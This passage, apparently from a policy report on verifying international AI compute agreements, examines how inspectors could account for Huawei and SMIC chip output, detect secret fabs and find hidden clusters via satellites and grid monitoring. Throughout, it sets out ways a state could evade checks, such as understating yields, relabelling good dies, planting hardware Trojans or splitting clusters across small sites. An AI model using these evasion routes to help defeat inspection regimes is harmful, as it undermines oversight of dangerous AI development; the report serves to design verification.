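Estimates from outside the fab are much less accurate than that. A reasonable guess for the yield of the Ascend 950's logic die is 35% to 50%, and in this example the difference between those two yields amounts to 650,000 H100-equivalents a year. That is more than Huawei's estimated output from Chinese logic and memory in 2026. Yields also usually rise as a fab gets better at a new process, so a fab could report an increase from 35% to 40% when the true yield had risen to 45%, and the increase would look plausible to inspectors who compared only the annual reports.

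Making enough whole wafers to hide would not take long either. At a 35% yield, 100,000 H100-equivalents require about 8,000 wafers, not counting packaging losses. SMIC could make that many in four days at its estimated advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month. Inspectors could easily miss the gap in monthly totals because wafers spend so long in production. If each wafer takes three months, the fab in the example has 30,000 in progress at any time, and a small percentage error in that count could hide the loss of many wafers. Inspectors would do better to number each wafer and track it individually.

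### Checks that narrow the error

The fab already has to test every die, so the simplest improvement is to have someone else watch or run the test. Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose this in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* for a small security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check how the chip is used. A party other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and each batch would go to a randomly chosen testing site. Cameras and resident staff from each bloc of countries would watch the factory. To misreport results, a fab would then need help from a test site it could not choose.

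The same approach would suit AI dies, although there are far more of them and their tests reveal more about the design. Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as a working die, because one that fails Huawei's standard for an Ascend 950 might still do most of an Ascend's work with its faulty cores switched off. An agreement could avoid arguments over grades by requiring that every die either go into a registered package or be destroyed as scrap.

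Scrap needs a count and a second test. The count is easy, since the layout fixes the number of dies on a wafer. If 143 dies enter the test and 50 pass, 93 should arrive at the shredder. The second test guards against a fab that labels good dies as faulty and plans to recover them later. Suppose the true yield is 35% and the fab reports 34%. One rejected die in 66 then works. If inspectors retest 200 rejects chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one working die is

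1 − (65/66)²⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Catching an understatement of a tenth of a percentage point with the same confidence would take about 2,000 retests, still a tiny share of 11 million rejects. These odds hold only if the route from the test machine to the shredder is sealed. Otherwise, the fab could swap the good dies for dead ones from old wafers. A few working dies among the rejects would prove little on their own, because a borderline die can fail one test and pass the next. Inspectors would need to know how often this normally happens before accusing anyone.

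Serial numbers make substitution harder, but a fab that writes them into dies electronically can give two dies the same number. One remedy is an identifier that the chip derives from tiny random differences in its own circuits, which nobody can deliberately reproduce. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) proposes such an identifier to guard against cloning and overproduction, in which a fab makes more chips than its customer ordered. That customer wants to catch the fab, but Huawei and SMIC might cheat together, so the identifier would help only if inspectors read it themselves before any die could leave the test room.

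Inspectors could also check the chip count against memory, which comes from a different company, CXMT. The 86,000 hidden packages in the example would need about 8 million gigabytes of HBM if each had 96 GB, as Epoch AI expects for the Ascend 950DT. That is more than a third of the Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expects in finished Ascends in 2026, and a gap that large in CXMT's accounts would be hard to miss. A gap would be easier to hide for the Ascend 950PR, because it apparently uses memory closer to the kind in phones and laptops, which CXMT makes in huge quantities.

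Packaging would be a better check on the 950PR. Every package needs a base and, in most designs, an interposer, so inspectors could compare the numbers of these parts and finished packages. They could also retest and destroy failed packages, as they would with dies. These counts would cover only declared packaging plants, so they would not show whether missing dies went to a secret one, though the parts suppliers' accounts might.

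Guards at the factory gate would add little because dies are so small and light. Inspectors can detect a missile by weighing the vehicle carrying it, but a bare 400 mm² die weighs about 0.7 g. The 172,000 dies behind one percentage point of yield weigh roughly 125 kg and would fit in the boot of a car. Inspectors would have to control the dies inside the building, where the wafers pass through a small number of rooms. According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes guidelines for designing nuclear facilities that are easy to inspect. New fabs could follow similar guidelines, with a single exit for finished wafers and another for scrap.

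Inspectors would also have to check that the fab declared its AI wafers as such. Wasil and colleagues suggest examining samples partway through production. Even a crude image would help, because a wafer of 400 mm² dies has 143 large rectangles, while a wafer of phone processors has several hundred small ones. A designer could evade that check by building an AI chip from many small dies, though it would perform somewhat worse and be harder to package, so inspectors would sometimes need to look at the circuits.

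Once packages are in data centres, random visits can reveal missing ones without a full count. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture until destruction. If 3% of registered packages had disappeared, a check of 100 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. These checks can't detect packages that were never registered, so inspectors would depend on the earlier counts to find those.

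Staff could provide a further check, because many engineers at a fab know its true yield. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking claims about chip production, among other things. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A few people in the test department might be enough to falsify a yield figure, whereas producing a second set of wafers would involve many more.

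Together, these checks could probably bring the error in yield estimates for a cooperative fab well below one percentage point. But they would require inspectors in the test room all year, not just for an annual visit.

### How nuclear inspectors handle missing material

Nuclear safeguards have relied on this kind of accounting for decades. States declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the declared amounts with their own measurements. At the end of each period, they calculate the material unaccounted for, which is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing stock. The result is rarely zero, even when no material has been diverted, because some plutonium sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. Inspectors therefore check whether the difference is larger than normal error would explain.

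The IAEA's published goal is to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of separated plutonium within about a month. That quantity is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out a bomb. At a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects a material balance to have an error of about 1% of the material that passes through (one standard deviation). For a large plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, the error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the annual balance alone could not meet the goal.

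Inspectors make up for this with other methods. Baker lists seals and cameras, unique identifiers, checks that a building matches its declared design, and continuous monitoring at the perimeter. He found that in each of three areas of nuclear arms control, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failures. That record is encouraging, but those systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations.

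Applied to the fab in the example, the comparison looks like this:

| | Large reprocessing plant | Example fab |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly throughput | 8 tonnes of plutonium | 17.2 million dies |
| Loss to detect under a strict rule | 8 kg (0.1%) | 64 working dies (0.0004%) |
| Loss to detect under a loose rule | – | 200,000 working dies (1.2%) |
| Main source of error | Measuring the material | Telling working dies from faulty ones |

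The strict rule for the fab uses the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, above which a party must declare a cluster. Two wafers would supply more than enough working dies to reach it. The loose rule assumes that an agreement with a limit of 10²⁷ operations could tolerate anything below 50,000 H100-equivalents. No agreement has yet set a "significant quantity" for chips, and the choice of that quantity matters more than any of the checks. Inspectors using a factory account might realistically detect a loss of 1%, but they could not be expected to notice 64 missing dies out of 17 million. A treaty with such a low threshold would therefore have to rely on finding the finished clusters.

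Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium. Inspectors can count dies exactly, so a discrepancy of 1,000 dies would not be a measurement error. They would also have more time after a theft, because a thief with bare dies would still need months to package them, find memory, build servers and train a model. But dies vary in quality, and a tray of 100 may contain 100 processors or 100 pieces of useless silicon. Fab inspectors would therefore mostly have to measure the quality of the dies, rather than the quantity of material that nuclear inspectors measure.

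### Can inspectors trust a chip made by the state they are checking?

Some proposals would reduce the need for counting by giving each chip a secret cryptographic key, which it would use to sign statements about its location or what it has computed. Baker and colleagues also discuss chips that run only with regular authorisation. If such a lock worked, a stolen chip would soon stop being useful, and a 1% error in the count of a factory's output would matter much less.

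A state that makes its own chips can undermine this from the start. Somebody has to put the key into the chip or record the key that the chip generates, normally during manufacture or testing. If the manufacturer keeps a copy, it can sign false reports on an ordinary computer while the real chip does something else, without having to break into the chip as a foreign buyer would. It could also add a hidden circuit, or hardware Trojan, that turns off the lock when it receives a particular signal. Or it could make some chips with no lock at all. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no technical mechanism would prevent a country with its own chip production from doing that.

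*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, places the risk of hardware Trojans mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing. Huawei chips made by SMIC are both designed and manufactured in China.

Inspectors could look for hidden circuits, known as hardware Trojans. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking a random sample of about one finished device in 1,000, testing it thoroughly and imaging it in detail. If an attacker slips n altered devices into production and inspectors sample a share p of all devices, the chance of picking at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 altered devices and a sampling rate of one in 1,000, that is 63%. A Trojan built into every chip would be in the first one sampled. Recognising a Trojan under the microscope is harder than sampling a device that contains one.

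Inspectors cannot currently confirm that a chip has no undeclared logic, even when it has only millions of transistors with features of about 50 nm. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), which describes equipment for nuclear inspections, rules out ordinary digital chips for this reason. At the density of SMIC's N+3 process, a 400 mm² die could hold about 45 billion transistors, with much finer features. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, notes that researchers have made hardware Trojans by changing only the chemical impurities that determine how transistors behave. The layout stays the same, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change.

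Even honest manufacturers struggle to make these features secure. Baker and colleagues write that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protected computing. Some flaws can't be repaired after manufacture. If such a flaw required replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, the replacements would cost $120 billion.

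*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford study (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), surveys the threats from design to manufacturing and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of defence, with the strictest checks on the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm. In a fab that makes both phone processors and Ascends, inspectors would concentrate on the Ascends and on any circuit that signs reports. The study also proposes neutral verification authorities, which could examine designs and production data that the two rivals would not show each other.

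Another approach is to move the security features to a small separate processor, which both sides can examine more thoroughly than a whole AI chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design one together, or that each could supply its own and the device would lock if their outputs differed. They also suggest locking the factory's machines so that they can produce only the agreed design. These measures could make the processor trustworthy, but an Ascend would still run without it. Inspectors would have to make sure that every Ascend received one, so they would still need to account for every Ascend the factory made.

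### Measuring from outside the chip

A more promising option for rival states is to monitor the data going in and out of AI chips, without having to trust the chips themselves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting monitoring devices called network taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap calculates hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, but they can later demand the data behind some of them. If the operator hands over a different version, its hash won't match the one recorded by the tap.

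The working draft describes how such a system might operate between two states that distrust each other's electronics:

1. A glass splitter copies the light in a cable, and the inspectors' tap turns the copied data into hashes. The operator keeps the data and checks that the tap sends out nothing else.
2. The inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator puts the matching data into a sealed computing room inside its own data centre.
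3. Each side uses its own trusted computer in that room to check the data against the hashes and rerun the declared work.
4. A result leaves the room only if both computers agree on it.

Rerunning AI work takes fast chips, and perhaps neither side fully trusts them. The draft proposes that a simple, trusted computer send the inputs to a fast chip without revealing the operator's declared answer. Even a rigged chip then has to do the calculation, because it has no answer to copy. The only parts both sides must trust are simple optical ones such as the splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together.

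The system could use existing components, and the draft's target cost is below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware. But it relies on guards and inspections to make sure that no data leaves by another route. Training is also harder to monitor than the use of finished models. A few hundred chips can run a finished model by themselves, but a training run may spread over a whole data centre, so the taps would have to surround all of it or connect to its very fast internal network.

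Much of this still needs development. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing would not be verifiable today, but would be after five years of serious effort. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether external devices can handle every chip that lacks built-in security features. Their fallback, which doesn't require trusting the chip, is to switch off the hardware and verify that it stays off.

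External devices, such as taps on cables, can replace on-chip reporting in a declared data centre, but they can't replace a lock that disables stolen chips, because inspectors can't install them in a data centre they don't know about. Inspectors therefore need a more accurate factory account for chips that a state makes itself than for imported chips with a trustworthy lock.

### Protecting the factory's secrets

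A fab has good reasons to limit what inspectors see. Competitors would like to know its process settings, machines and customers' designs, and the fab may also make chips for the military. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because being open enough to prove compliance can also make a state less secure. They consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

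Yield is especially hard to keep secret because inspectors would learn it from the material balance. They would need to know how many dies a fab tested and how many it shipped, and dividing the second number by the first gives the yield. American officials could use SMIC's yields to judge how well their export controls were working. Keeping the figure from them would depend on who the inspectors were and what they were allowed to report. A neutral authority, as in the Oxford study, could keep the yield to itself and tell governments only whether the account balanced. This would require China to trust the authority not to leak and the United States to trust it not to overlook a gap.

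Some protections are simple. Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting inspectors' access to what they need for their task. A fab could admit them to the test room, scrap room and wafer store, but cover the control screens of the process machines. Baker and colleagues note that the host's representatives accompany nuclear inspectors at all times. Baker found that states accepted inspectors close to sensitive nuclear facilities, but he expects them to accept less intrusion for AI while they consider it a lower priority.

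Special instruments could reveal even less. A camera over the finished wafers might report only the number and size of the dies on each wafer, without storing an image of the circuits. Both sides would need to trust that the camera's own chips contained no hidden logic. The warhead equipment avoids complex chips by using individual transistors and resistors, and confines the sensitive signals to 15 components that inspectors can check one by one. It would be hard to make a die-counting camera that simple. Instead, each side could supply its own camera, and they could compare the counts and investigate any disagreement.

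Inspectors could use hashes for the fab's records as well as for a data centre's traffic. Every day the fab would give inspectors a hash of its complete test log. Later, the inspectors would choose a few batches at random, ask for those entries in full, and compare them with scrap from the same batches. The fab would reveal its results for only a small part of production, and it could not rewrite the log after learning which batches the inspectors had picked. However, a hash shows only that a record has not changed since the fab hashed it. Inspectors would still have to retest scrap to find out whether the record was true.

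Aarne and Petrie would publish the inspection procedures and pay outsiders to find weaknesses in them. The procedures themselves do not need to be secret, because the member states, which are the most likely to cheat, would know them anyway.

Military production is the hardest case. China might give inspectors full access to its commercial lines but bar them from a line that makes chips for the armed forces. With the die size and yield in the example, a line that starts 1,000 wafers a month could make enough dies in a year for about 150,000 H100-equivalents before packaging losses. An error of three and a half percentage points at the main fab would amount to the same number. An agreement could let the military keep its circuits secret, but inspectors would still have to count the wafers and check the size of the dies.

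## Could a state run a chip factory that nobody else knows of?

A factory account covers only the factories a state declares. A state that wanted AI chips outside the account could build a fab in secret or leave an existing one off its declaration. An advanced fab is very hard to build unnoticed, and outsiders spotted several of Huawei's while still under construction. Outsiders have had much less success finding out who controls those fabs, what the fabs make and in what quantity.

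### The case against a secret fab

An advanced fab needs a large cleanroom, a steady supply of very pure water and hundreds of machines. It also needs many engineers and technicians with know-how that takes years to build up, according to *Introduction to AI chip making in China* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The table uses SMIC's published figures to roughly estimate the scale of the last section's example, a fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month.

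| | SMIC as a whole | Share for 10,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.1 billion in 2025, when it added about 50,000 wafers a month | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity | 30 kWh per mask layer on a 300 mm wafer | 33 MW |
| Staff | 20,233 people for about 420,000 wafers a month | 500 people |

The investment figure comes from The Standard's *SMICs net profit jump 61pc to US1728m beats expectation*, and the capacity figures come from TrendForce. SMIC's *2023 Environmental, Social and Governance Report* gives the number of staff and an electricity use of 13.19 kWh per mask layer on a 200 mm wafer. SMIC's *Interim Report* (2026) counts a 300 mm wafer as 2.25 200 mm wafers, which implies about 30 kWh per mask layer on a 300 mm wafer. The 33 MW estimate also assumes 80 mask layers per wafer. The staffing estimate is only approximate because it divides the number of staff by a capacity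 figure from a year later. All three estimates are probably too low for an advanced fab, because most of SMIC's wafers carry older chips that need fewer steps.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because a fab capable of making them is too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to remain true for some years. Scher and Thiergart also think building a covert chip supply chain would be very difficult, and that international rules with whistleblower programmes might be enough to expose one. A secret logic fab would still need memory and packaging, so workers at other factories might also notice signs of it.

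Koopmanschap and Barten add that building a fab covertly becomes feasible as the computing needed for a violation falls, because the fab can be smaller and simpler. Two wafers would supply enough dies to reach the draft treaty's limit for undeclared clusters. But making fewer chips doesn't make production simpler, since even a single 7 nm wafer has to pass through every type of machine in the process, operated by people who know it. A simpler fab would be enough only if older chips were good enough for the violation.

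They also expect a covert fab to remain easier to find than the data centre that uses its chips. That may be true of its building and machines, but not of its electricity use. At SMIC's average electricity use per wafer, a fab that took a year to make the 8,000 wafers needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 2 MW, while the finished chips would draw about 100 MW. A small fab would use more electricity per wafer, because its cleanroom has to run day and night whatever the output, but even five times as much would be only 11 MW.

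Baker suggests looking for undeclared fabs by watching for signs of construction and unexplained sales by fab suppliers, but a state with its own toolmakers would make few such purchases abroad.

China also kept its EUV prototype out of the news for most of 2025. The engineers who built it worked under false names, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), which summarises the Reuters investigation. But a laboratory prototype is much easier to hide than a fab, and foreign intelligence services may have known about it earlier.

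### What outsiders learned about Huawei's fabs

Warnings about Huawei's fabs began in 2023, when the SIA, a chip industry association, suggested that Huawei was buying and building fabs under other companies' names, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*. Press reports named two fabs that Huawei had acquired and said it was helping two companies, PXW and Pensun, build new ones.

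In October 2024 Patel and colleagues combined satellite photographs, company records and figures on tool purchases. They estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools that year, more than half with US companies. They also found that a start-up called Pengjin was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW. PXW was on the US Entity List but Pengjin was not, so Pengjin could import nearly all the tools that PXW could not. They wrote that finding this had taken only a few satellite photographs and very little time.

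Patel and colleagues found a closer connection at SMIC, where a bridge with an automated overhead track can carry wafers between two buildings, making them effectively one fab. US rules treated them as separate fabs. One made advanced logic chips and was on the Entity List, but SMIC could import tools for the other, which it said ran only older processes. Patel's team suspects that the buildings share production over the bridge. The photographs support this suspicion but can't show which wafers cross or which machines process them.

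An agreement would therefore have to define a fab by its physical connections rather than its legal owner. At SMIC, the layout checks and gate monitoring that Baker proposes would have to cover both buildings and the bridge.

The *Financial Times* investigated three more sites in May 2025, all in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. It compared satellite images from 2022 and April 2025, spoke to people familiar with the matter and visited the area. Two of the three plants formally belonged to the toolmaker SiCarrier and the state-owned memory company SwaySure, but many observers thought Huawei controlled them, according to Asia Business Daily. Summaries of the investigation differ on how far the work had got, which is hard to tell from satellite images because a finished building looks much the same from above whether or not the production line inside is running. OODA Loop's *Satellite images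 reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* describes a line that Huawei was still building, while heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* reports that Huawei had apparently started up its own plant.

| Evidence | What it revealed | What it left unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Location, size, building dates, neighbours, the wafer bridge | Process, products and output |
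| Company records | Legal owners and some links between companies | Who is really in control |
| Tool sales | Total spending and how fast it grew | Which fab uses each tool |
| Informants and visits | Huawei's role and the purpose of the sites | How many wafers they make |

Tool sales reveal little about individual fabs, partly because, as Patel and colleagues point out, a buyer can have a machine delivered to a warehouse and move it into any fab later. Advanced machines send detailed data to the manufacturer's support staff, which could help show how a fab uses them. But Patel and colleagues write that Chinese national security law prevents US toolmakers from passing this data to foreign parties. An agreement could make an exception for inspectors.

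The size of Huawei's fab network is disputed. In 2025 DIGITIMES relayed Korean reports that Huawei directly or indirectly controlled seven companies with 11 fabs. More than a year later, TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel and Nvidia in the dust* repeated the figure of at least 11 and noted that Huawei denied the claims. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government were planning a memory fab in Shenzhen. *China's Memory Manufacturing Push* cites industry sources who expect the fab to process 140,000 wafers a month, but adds that nobody has independently confirmed the plans.

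Uncertainty about output matters most for an agreement. If Huawei's fabs together make more than SMIC, as reports cited by Patel and colleagues suggested they might by 2026, they could produce the wafers for 100,000 H100-equivalents in a few days. If they are still mostly trial lines, the same wafers might take many months. Satellite images show the buildings but not how much they produce.

Huawei's chip laboratory in Shanghai is a similar case. It stands on a campus with 104 buildings, and foreign analysts had known of it for some time when state television showed it in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Beijing put Huawei’s secret chip lab on national TV* (2026). The broadcaster did not say what the laboratory was developing.

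These cases are decent evidence that a large new fab will be noticed, since journalists and analysts found the Shenzhen sites without secret intelligence. They can't show how many sites everyone missed. They also come from a period when Huawei was buying billions of dollars' worth of foreign tools, which drew attention to it.

An agreement gives outsiders more options once they have found a fab. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes watching for the construction of new fabs, inspecting existing ones, and checking satellite images and electricity use to confirm that a fab has shut down. Inspectors could ask to enter a suspected fab, and if the state refused, the draft treaty would require production there to stop.

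### Would uncounted chips show up in a data centre?

If a known fab secretly shipped chips that no inspector had counted, the next chance to find them would be in use. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large cluster needs a large power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how visible these signs are at different sizes:

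| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What is visible from outside | Detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 m² | Mostly works |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Difficult |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Infeasible |

The 10 MW boundary rests mainly on one test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single test can't establish the smallest site a satellite could find, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The power figure is plausible. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists a data centre in Virginia with 88,000 H100-equivalents and 82 MW for its computers,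 or 0.93 kW per H100-equivalent.

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They also use production figures to estimate an upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Of about 20.2 million AI chips in the world, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect much of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave around a million chips for any hidden cluster. But this limit is unreliable for chips made at SMIC or in Huawei's own fabs, because outsiders can't count them.

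A hidden cluster could be spread over several sites. According to Scher and Thiergart, a state that already had the chips could probably hide a site with 5,000 of them. If the chips were H100s, the site would need about 6 MW, as much power as 5,500 American homes use. With methods for splitting training between sites, 20 of these could do the work of one data centre with 100,000 chips, at some extra cost. This is one of their main reasons for favouring chip tracking over searches for data centres. Their argument is weaker for a state that makes its own chips, because a search for data centres may be the only check left if the accounting of its factories fails.

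People could reveal sites that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could work even if a state divided its chips among fairly small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious, because a small site has fewer employees and leaves fewer records. Epoch AI's search, which uses news reports and permits as well as images, misses many smaller sites. Epoch AI warns that data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

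### The power signature of Ascend chips

A hidden cluster of Ascends would probably use more power than Nvidia chips with the same computing capacity. The Ascend 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100, so a cluster needs nearly twice as many chips to match a given number of H100s. The power needed for a given capacity is

power = H100-equivalents × power per chip / H100-equivalents per chip

The result depends on how much power each Ascend draws, including its share of the server. The table shows the power needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents under three assumptions, taking an H100's power draw as 1 kW.

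| Power per Ascend | Cluster of 910Cs | Cluster of 950s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 kW | 9.5 MW | 15 MW |
| 1 kW | 13 MW | 20 MW |
| 1.25 kW | 16 MW | 25 MW |

At 1 kW per chip, a cluster of 950s would reach 10 MW with about 5,100 H100-equivalents, so satellites might detect it at half the computing power of an Nvidia cluster. If Ascends also reach a smaller share of their peak speed in training than Nvidia chips do, a state would need even more chips and power for the same training run. Inspectors would lose this advantage only if a 950 used no more than about half as much power as an H100.

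Doubling the power draw helps detection near the 10 MW boundary but makes little difference for small sites. A cluster with 1,000 H100-equivalents would draw 2 MW instead of 1 MW, and would still be hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building. A large power supply is also weak evidence by itself in China. Patel and colleagues describe many multi-gigawatt substations at aluminium plants there, so inspectors would have to check what the electricity was used for.

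### Watching the electricity grid

Satellite images show only the outside of a building, but electricity meters show how its power use changes over time. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether grid data could reveal clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, the draft treaty's limit. Such a cluster would draw about 16 kW, or 26 kW with cooling, as much as 20 American households use, so an operator could not hide it behind an ordinary household meter.

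For commercial and industrial customers, Parshall uses the average load and the load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. Most businesses use much less electricity at night, so their load factor is around 0.5. An AI cluster runs day and night and has a load factor close to 1. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States have an average load above 25 kW. In a sample of 796 buildings above 50 kW, six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. A cluster with its own meter would therefore stand out, and inspectors could visit the few buildings that looked similar.

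Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kW each. The utility compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, and a gap showed where someone was taking power. The utility eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

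If a small cluster shares an electricity meter with a much larger customer, the meter readings cannot directly reveal it. Parshall calculates how many random inspections would be needed in such cases. He assumes the larger customer uses at least five times as much power as the cluster, which leaves about 235,000 possible sites in the United States for a cluster of 16 chips. The calculation is much the same as the one for retesting scrap at a fab.

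The table shows how many visits a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within the two years allowed for the training run.

| Operations in the training run | Sites with 16 chips | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,600 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 |

Larger training runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and finding one is enough to expose the violation. Under Parshall's worst-case assumptions about where the clusters are, the three figures rise to about 40,000, 6,700 and 800. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. At the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, a violation would need only one or two sites, so inspectors would have to visit most of the 235,000 to be reasonably sure of finding one. The calculation also assumes that inspectors always recognise a cluster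 when they visit.

Parshall's results apply to a government searching its own country with meter readings it trusts. The study leaves out off-grid electricity, and its counts of possible sites are for the United States. In China, the readings would come from companies that answer to the government under inspection. The method could help Beijing find Chinese companies that broke the rules, but foreign inspectors checking on Beijing would need their own meters on the power lines and permission to visit hundreds or thousands of sites a year.
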